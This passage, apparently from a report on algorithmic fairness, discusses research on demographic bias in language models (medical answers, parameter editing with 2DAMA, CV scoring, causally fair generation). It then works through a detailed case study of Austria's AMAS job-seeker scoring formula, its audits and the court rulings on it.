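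In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on answers from a stronger one, which raised the small model's accuracy on difference-awareness questions from 39.0 to 68.8 per cent. They found that the model's explanations could become more harmful as its answers became more accurate, so they added a stage that finds and repairs harmful explanations. This harm is hard to measure because the automatic tools they used were not designed for answers that have to mention demographic groups.

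### Medical questions

The difference-awareness benchmarks leave out medicine, where sex and age often matter. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, a November 2026 audit, cites earlier tests of five commercial models on emergency cases. Changing only the patient's gender altered 9.9 to 43.8 per cent of the answers, depending on the model. Some of those changes may be right, because abdominal pain in a young woman can be a sign of a dangerous pregnancy, which a model could miss if it gave her the same answer as a man.

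*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) uses a design that avoids this ambiguity. Clinicians wrote cases in which the patient's sex should have no influence on the diagnosis, and the researchers produced male, female and neutral versions of each. If the diagnoses differ more between versions than between repeated runs, the model is using sex without a medical reason. This is a conditional comparison like the one between older and younger borrowers, except that the researchers build the matching cases instead of finding them.

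Asking a model to consider diversity creates a different problem, because the model may add demographic details missing from the question. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) tested 47 models on medical exam questions. With a diversity prompt, the share of answers containing such additions rose from 0.7 to 33.1 per cent. Most additions were harmless, such as correct statements about how common a disease is in some population. But in 2.4 per cent of the responses to these prompts, the addition changed the answer, almost always to a wrong one.

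A chatbot, unlike a credit model, can ask for the information it lacks. Experts consulted for *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) described a patient's age and reproductive history as useful mainly for deciding what to ask next, and as poor evidence of how the patient feels. They were even more cautious about race and education. Wang and colleagues recommend something similar for translation. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translation system can offer both English versions of a sentence about a doctor and let the user choose.

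### Editing the model's parameters

A developer can also change the model itself. Limisiewicz and colleagues propose 2DAMA, a method that edits some of the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. The method is meant to remove gender stereotypes while keeping factual gender, the gender that a word such as "king" actually conveys. 2DAMA works in four steps.

1. Feed the model prompts about 219 professions that people associate with one sex, such as "The salesperson laughed because", and record the numbers that pass through its middle and upper layers.
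2. Do the same with 13 pairs of words that have a factual gender, such as "king" and "queen".
3. Find the patterns in those numbers that vary with the stereotypes, and check how strongly each pattern also varies with factual gender.
4. Change the layers' parameters so that they no longer pass on the stereotyped patterns, but spare the patterns that mostly carry factual gender.

The last step builds on an existing method called LEACE, which looks for the smallest change that removes a signal. If *X* is the list of numbers in a layer and *Z* is the stereotype, it finds the transformation *P* that minimises

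*E*‖*PX* − *X*‖² subject to Cov(*PX*, *Z*) = 0,

where Cov is covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. Limisiewicz and colleagues prove that this leaves factual gender intact if the model stores it separately from stereotypes. They don't expect real models to meet that condition, which is why 2DAMA needs a threshold for deciding which patterns to spare.

To measure the result, they used professions that had played no part in the editing. Earlier research had given each one a stereotype score *s* and a factual score *f*, both running from −1 for female to 1 for male. They then fitted

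*P*(he) − *P*(she) = *a*ₛ*s* + *a*_f *f* + *b*,

so *a*ₛ is the influence of stereotypes on the pronoun and *a*_f is the influence of factual gender. A good edit lowers the first and keeps the second.

| Model | Version | Influence of stereotypes | Influence of factual gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Original | 0.244 | 0.322 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotypes erased, nothing spared | 0.098 | 0.159 |
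| Llama 2 13B | 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 0.262 | 0.333 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotypes erased, nothing spared | 0.084 | 0.157 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 |

In Llama 2 13B, the debiasing method 2DAMA halved the influence of stereotypes but also cut the influence of factual gender by 36 per cent. The fitted difference in pronoun probabilities between a fully female word and a fully male one, such as "queen" and "king", shrank from 64 percentage points to 41. Erasing everything linked to stereotypes removed more of the stereotypes, but it cut the influence of factual gender by 51 per cent. In Llama 3 8B, sparing some patterns preserved more factual gender but also brought back a good deal of stereotyping. Developers therefore have to trade removing stereotypes against preserving factual gender, and the phrase "keep factual gender" in the paper's subtitle is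 too strong.

This happens because the signals for stereotypes and factual gender overlap. In each edited layer of Llama 2 13B, the method removed about 99 per cent of the covariance with stereotypes but kept only 31 to 46 per cent of the covariance with factual gender. There was a similar overlap in the invented lender's repayment records.

The side effects were more serious in translation. Editing a translation model reduced the accuracy gap between stereotypical and unstereotypical Czech sentences from 26 to 18 points, but increased the gap between male and female professions from 2 to 15 points. A setting that preserved more factual gender information limited the profession gap to 7 points, but left the stereotype gap at 22. Stereotypes also vary between countries. More than 70 per cent of doctors in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are women, compared with 36 per cent in the US, so a list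 of stereotyped professions written in English may be wrong elsewhere.

A later method called SPLICE seems to manage the trade-off better. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) reports that SPLICE greatly reduced reliance on stereotypes while preserving or increasing the use of factual gender, whereas LEACE greatly reduced the use of factual gender. *BioPro* (2025) extends the idea to pictures and captions, reducing gender bias where the input leaves gender open and keeping gender where the input makes it explicit. All three methods deal with gender in fairly simple tasks. They also require someone to label examples as factual or stereotyped, which is easy for a word like "king" but much harder for a gap in a CV.

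### What moves the score of a CV

A language model used in hiring might score men's CVs higher than women's because of experience, names or both. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) introduces a set of 60,884 artificial CVs to separate these causes. Earlier tests often attached different names to the same CV, which shows whether names matter but breaks the normal links between sex, education and experience. Yu and colleagues instead drew each applicant's sex, race, age, education and state of residence from a US population survey. They added names and years of experience from other national statistics, then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a CV.

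The CVs cover five occupations. Four language models and four vision-language models, which can also read images, scored each CV from 0 to 100 for its fit with a job description. Yu and colleagues then used path-specific effects to split the influence of sex or race on the score into three parts:

- a direct effect, which none of the recorded details explains
- an effect through qualifications, meaning education and years of experience
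- an effect through stand-ins, meaning the applicant's name and state of residence.

The CVs for each occupation came as text, as images, and as images with an artificial profile photo. With two protected attributes and four models for each format, that made 120 tests.

| Pattern | Tests showing it |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, although the CV does not state the attribute | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancel out, leaving no clear overall gap | 6 of 120 |
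| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through stand-ins only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and stand-ins | 53 of 120 |

The most common patterns are mixtures, and comparing average scores cannot separate their components. In the six cases where the effects cancelled out, this comparison would have shown no problem with the model. Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons, which is a good reason not to give the model photos.

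Yu and colleagues interpret the 49 cases of a direct effect as evidence that models infer an applicant's sex or race from other details, such as names, and then use it. But their diagram already has a path for names. A model that sees only the text of a CV can't respond to the applicant's sex once everything in the text that depends on sex is held fixed. Some of the direct effect must therefore come from details that the recorded variables describe too coarsely, or from errors in the estimates. For variables with many categories, the researchers merged the categories into broader groups, so two quite different names could have counted as the same. The 49 cases are probably further evidence of stand-ins, and the distinction between direct and stand-in effects is not reliable.

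The counts also don't show how large the effects were. The occupations average about 12,000 CVs each, enough for a very small effect to be statistically significant. At the usual 5 per cent level, 120 tests would produce about six false positives of any one kind, so the two patterns with a single path could be partly due to chance.

Sorting the variables is a bigger difficulty. Yu and colleagues treat effects through qualifications as legally defensible if the employer can show business necessity, and effects through names and addresses as impermissible. But education is not automatically defensible, as the unlawful diploma requirement in *Griggs* shows. Years of experience can reflect earlier discrimination or time spent caring for children. Conversely, an applicant's state could be a fair consideration for a job that requires a local licence. The researchers acknowledge that their sorting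 is only one plausible choice and that others may suit other countries or jobs. A vendor that says its software uses only qualifications, as Workday does, could use a test like this to support the claim, but it would also have to defend the list of qualifications.

Population-based CVs are also tidier than real ones. The researchers could not check their estimates against the true amount of bias in the models, which is unknown. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, are no longer among the strongest.

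The direction of bias in hiring may also have changed. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) compared 29 models. Those trained only on ordinary text showed small demographic effects, while those further trained to follow instructions and human preferences were far more sensitive to an applicant's group. They favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. An employer therefore cannot assume that a model will repeat human recruiters' prejudices. Training a model to behave well also does not guarantee that it will ignore group membership when ranking applicants, even if it refuses to acknowledge a real group difference in a quiz.

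### Generating profiles with chosen effects removed

Public bodies increasingly test their software on artificial records to protect privacy, and a language model asked to complete such records may fill them with stereotypes. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) describes an analyst who gives a model a person's age and sex and asks for a story that includes the person's education, employment and salary. The analyst wants to remove the direct effect of sex on employment and salary but allow any effect that passes through education.

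Their method surrounds the language model with a separate statistical model.

1. A language model identifies which facts the request supplies and which it asks for.
2. The system estimates from survey data how those facts go together in the real population.
3. It obtains a causal diagram, either from a library or from a language model's suggestion.
4. The user chooses which direct, indirect and spurious effects to remove, and lists the business necessities whose paths should stay. The system adjusts the survey data accordingly.
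5. It draws a set of facts from the adjusted data, tells the language model to write a story containing them, and checks that the story does.

Suppose that, in the survey, 80 per cent of 40-year-old men and 65 per cent of 40-year-old women work full time. If the user removes every effect of sex, with men as the reference group, 80 per cent of the generated 40-year-olds of each sex will work full time. Okanović and colleagues prove that, if the diagram is right, removing all these effects makes the generated facts independent of sex among people with the same background characteristics, such as age. If the user allows the path through education, any part of the gap that comes from education remains.

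The user can't always allow one variable without allowing others. If education affects employment, and sex affects both, then allowing employment as a reason for different salaries generally means allowing education too. Otherwise the data may not determine how much of sex's effect on salary to keep.

The method also applies when a model predicts the protected attribute from other information about a person. An analyst might supply a 40-year-old's degree, full-time job and salary of $52,000, and ask for the person's sex. An ordinary model may base its guess on the salary. After the system removes all the effects of sex, the prediction depends only on age.

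The researchers tested four models, ranging from 4 to 31 billion parameters, on three US surveys and one artificial population with known effects. Before removing any effects, the method reproduced the population's causal effects more closely than either ordinary prompting or prompts that listed the relevant probabilities. When it removed all the effects, the remaining gap between groups was statistically indistinguishable from zero in all 20 comparisons. In the artificial population, allowing the path through education left a larger salary gap, as intended.

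These consistent results are unsurprising, because the statistical model determines the facts and the language model only puts them into prose. They show that the system follows the user's instructions, but they don't show that the language model has become less prone to stereotypes. A story could give a woman the right salary and still describe her in demeaning terms. The method also needs representative population data and a credible causal diagram, and it can't keep the influence of some background characteristics while removing that of others.

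Removing the effects of sex from a record is also much better suited to invented people than to real ones, because it can mean changing the education or employment already in the record. An analyst can make those changes for a fictional applicant, but an employment service has to work with a real applicant's actual education and career.

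## The steps applied to Austria's score for job-seekers

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), spent several years building a model to help its advisers decide how much support to offer each job-seeker. The model, AMAS, used ten facts about a person, including sex, age and care duties, to estimate their chance of finding work. Advisers were to start using it routinely in January 2021. AMS published one of the model's formulas, so outsiders can check how each attribute affected the score.

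### The published formula

*Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) describes two scores. The short-term score is the chance of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months, and the long-term score is the chance of at least 180 days in the next two years. Job-seekers with a short-term score above 66 per cent went into the high group, those with a long-term score below 25 per cent went into the low group, and everyone else went into the medium group.

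The published formula gives the short-term score of people who have just registered and have a complete insurance record for the past four years:

chance = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˢ),

*s* = 0.10 − 0.14 (woman) − 0.13 (aged 30 to 49) − 0.70 (aged 50 or over) − 0.15 (care duties) + terms for the other facts.

Each term applies only to the people it describes. The starting point is a healthy Austrian man under 30 with only compulsory schooling, who lives in a district with good job prospects. He has done service work for at least three-quarters of the past four years and has not registered as unemployed before. His *s* is 0.10, so his chance is 52 per cent. The table shows the scores of people who differ from him only in sex, age and care duties.

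| Age | Man (%) | Woman without care duties (%) | Woman with care duties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 52 | 49 | 45 |
| 30 to 49 | 49 | 46 | 42 |
| 50 or over | 35 | 32 | 29 |

A man of 25 therefore scores 52 per cent, and a woman of 52 with care duties and the same record scores 29 per cent. Most of that difference comes from age. The deduction for being 50 or over is five times the deduction for being a woman, although the deduction for sex drew more public criticism.

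Men have only one column because the model counted care duties only for women. The size of the results table confirms this. The categories that Holl and colleagues list would give 108,000 combinations if care duties were counted for both sexes and 81,000 if they were counted only for women, and their table has 81,000.

### What a low score brings

A lower credit score is always bad for the applicant, but a lower AMAS score could mean more help or less. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) explains that the service meant to concentrate its support on the medium group because, in its experience, expensive programmes did little to improve the other two groups' chances of being hired. It expected the high group to find work anyway, and it planned to send the low group to an outside organisation.

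A 35-year-old man with a completed apprenticeship, which adds 0.28, and one earlier year in which he registered as unemployed, which adds 0.65, scores 71 per cent if he is otherwise like the man at the starting point. A woman with the same record scores 68 per cent, or 65 per cent if she has care duties. The mother falls just below the cutoff and into the medium group, so she gets more support than a father with the same record. Near the lower cutoff, a similar deduction could move a woman into the low group, and she would lose support. Nobody can calculate from the published formula which women this would affect, because Holl and colleagues give no coefficients for the long-term score.

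In their figures, 39 per cent of the men and 21 per cent of the women with complete records were in the high group at registration, and 3 per cent of the men and 5 per cent of the women were in the low group. The other 58 per cent of the men and 74 per cent of the women were in the medium group. Women were therefore more likely than men to be offered the most support, but also slightly more likely to lose some support. The lower cutoff mattered more as unemployment went on. After twelve months, 45 per cent of cases were in the low group, and after two years, 65 per cent were.

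It is less clear how much the low group stood to lose. PPC Land, a trade publication that covered the later court case, reports that the group could still use 90 to 95 per cent of support measures, but not expensive specialist training. *Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation from the Austrian research institute WIFO, found no systematic evidence that programmes work less well for people with low predicted chances than for those with medium ones. If programmes work at least as well for the low group, the service had no good reason to exclude them from expensive training, however accurately it had identified them.

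### What the target records

Days in work come from insurance records, so they depend far less on the service's own judgement than the invented lender's "good loans" did. But they do depend on employers, whose prejudice against women or people over 50 would lower those groups' scores.

Whether this is label bias depends on what the score is meant to measure. A forecast of who will find work in the present labour market should include the effect of employers' prejudice, but including it makes the score wrong as a measure of how capable someone is. An adviser who read 29 per cent as a judgement of the 52-year-old woman's ability would be blaming her for other people's decisions.

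Neither reading measures how much training would help each person, which the service needs to know to allocate it. Two people with the same 40 per cent chance may benefit very differently. Reading the formula's terms as effects would also be misleading. Past participation in a training course lowers *s* by 0.21, presumably because advisers had sent people with poorer prospects on courses, not because the courses did harm.

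### Sex, age and care duties compared

The use of age is the easiest of the three to defend in law, because the EU allows an exception for labour-market aims. It is harder to defend on the merits, because the formula deducts 0.70 for everyone aged 50 or over, whether they are 50 or 63, and cannot separate employers' reluctance to hire older people from any other cause.

The deduction for sex has no comparable exception, and the EU ban on sex discrimination covers vocational training as well as hiring. The service could have argued that a woman whom the lower score moved into the medium group was not treated less favourably, or that the extra support was positive action, which EU law permits within limits. Neither argument would have applied to a woman who lost training because her score was too low.

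Care duties are different because they can indicate a need that the service can address. A parent without childcare may need childcare more than a course. This is equally true of a single father, but the model did not include his care duties. According to Allhutter and colleagues, the president of the AMS justified this by saying that care duties had been found to have minimal impact on men's job prospects. If that is right, a separate term for fathers would have been close to zero, so the service could have included it with little effect on their scores. Publishing the term would have let others check the claim.

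Care duties might have little effect on fathers because their partners do most of the caring, or because employers hold children against mothers but not against fathers. The second reason is discrimination, and the deduction of 0.15 may reflect both. Because the deduction for care duties applies only to women, the deduction for sex compares women without care duties with all men, including fathers. A mother therefore receives both deductions and loses 0.29 relative to a father in the same position.

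### What an auditor could measure

Deleting sex from the model would not have removed all information about it, because only women could be recorded as having care duties in these data. Work history also carries information about sex, though less obviously. Having worked less than three-quarters of the reference period lowers *s* by 0.74, and a year at home with a child could put someone below that threshold if the time does not count as work. This deduction would reduce the 35-year-old mother's score from 65 to 47 per cent, a much larger drop than the deductions for sex and care duties produce together. A separate model scored people whose breaks left gaps in their insurance records. In Vienna, it put 29 per cent of such cases in the low group at registration and none in the high group.

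An auditor can test one form of conditional parity from the formula alone. Women and men who match on every other fact get different scores, so the model fails if the auditor accepts all those facts as explanatory variables. But the formula isn't enough to divide the 18-point gap between men's and women's shares of the high group into explained and unexplained parts. The auditor would also need the number of women and men with each combination of facts, which the service had but did not include in the documentation. Even with those counts, each combination would average only about five cases, since there were 440,000 cases and 81,000 combinations.

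A path analysis would need the same counts and a causal diagram. One path might run from sex through care duties and past work to the score, and another through occupation, since production work adds 0.17. The formula shows the direct effect of sex on the score but not its effect on actual employment, because something the model left out, such as the hours a person can work, could affect both their past record and their chance of a new job.

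We can also use the published hit rates to apply Hinsch's test of equal reliability. In the high group, 80 per cent of both men and women found enough work. In the low group, the forecast was right for 85 per cent of the men and 84 per cent of the women. AMAS therefore passes the test for people with complete records, which supports the service's claim that it described the market accurately.

### Testing and correcting the score

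Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, tested the version for young adults on 678 job-seekers under 25 who had registered in Vienna in 2014. They treat the published regression as a simplified stand-in for the service's procedure, which grouped people who shared the same characteristics. The model correctly classified 67 per cent of the people in their test data. Half of those it put in the high group found enough work, compared with 73 per cent in the service's documentation.

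Unexpectedly, the model's bias was towards scoring women too high. Women in this sample found work more often than men, by 9 percentage points, but the model exaggerated the difference, putting about 21 per cent of the women and only about 2 per cent of the men in the high group. Among people who did not find enough work, women were 19 points more likely than men to have been labelled high, an error that would have denied them support. A model can therefore harm women by scoring them too high as well as too low. The evidence about the size of the problem is weak, because the test data held only about 200 people, and the published rates imply that about ten of them were wrongly labelled high. Some may also have received help from advisers in the meantime.

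Achterhold and colleagues then adjusted the model's decisions so that its error rates were similar for both sexes. The gap between women's and men's shares of the high group fell from 19 percentage points to 2. But among people who did not find enough work, the share wrongly labelled high, an error that leaves them without help, rose from 7 to 11 per cent.

Averaging out sex, as the insurer did in the smoking example, would remove the unequal treatment of mothers and fathers. Men made up 61 per cent of the cases with complete records. With those weights, a 35-year-old parent of either sex with the apprenticeship record above would score 69 per cent. The mother's score would rise by 4 points, which would move her into the high group and reduce her support. Whether the correction helps mothers therefore depends on which cutoff they are near.

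### The dispute over "harsh reality"

The service's main defence was that the score captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. Women, older people and people in poor health find work less easily, and a model that left out these differences would overstate their chances. This argument is strong near the upper cutoff, where leaving them out would have led the service to treat some women as able to manage alone despite the obstacles they faced.

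Allhutter and colleagues answer that the model is not a neutral description, because its designers chose the data, the categories and the measure of success, and the service chose the cutoffs and what each group would receive, under pressure to save money. They also object that a score built from personal characteristics presents unemployment as a problem with the job-seeker and leaves out its wider causes.

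The critics have the stronger argument about the low group. An accurate forecast that employers will reject someone is at least as good a reason to offer more help as to offer less. The service needed evidence that its help would be wasted on the low group, and the WIFO evaluation suggests the opposite. Reserving a share of the budget for women would not have met the objection either, because it would set the total support for women without giving any to a woman whose score had excluded her.

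### The rulings and the end of the project

The legal case was about data protection, so it did not settle whether the use of sex was discriminatory. In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned AMAS from 1 January 2021 unless the employment service had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority argued that no law specifically authorised this kind of profiling, and that advisers might simply adopt the score. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020, ruling that existing law allowed the service to process the data and that advisers made the final decision.

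The authority appealed to the country's highest administrative court. Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023) agreed that there was a legal basis for processing the data but set the judgment aside for another reason. Two weeks earlier, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice had held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if what happens next depends decisively on it. EU data-protection law bans such decisions unless an exception applies. The Austrian court held that the score could still be decisive even though advisers were instructed and trained not to accept it unquestioningly, so the lower court had to examine how much the outcome depended on it.

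On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the service again. It found that advisers always interviewed the job-seeker first, could correct the score, and had to consider factors the model left out, such as motivation, debts and housing. According to PPC Land, the software could not overwrite advisers' corrections, and the service monitored whether advisers were routinely accepting the software's results. The court allowed no ordinary appeal, though Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that an extraordinary appeal remained possible.

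Eurofound also describes the ruling as supporting the tool's continued use, but the tool no longer existed by then. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the ban had also covered storing the data, so the service deleted almost everything in autumn 2020, at a loss of about €2.5 million. After the ruling, the head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, said that the service would not revive AMAS and that anyone building such a system today would probably use AI instead of regression. The model remains defunct in 2026, and although a court cleared its data processing, no court has examined its use of sex.
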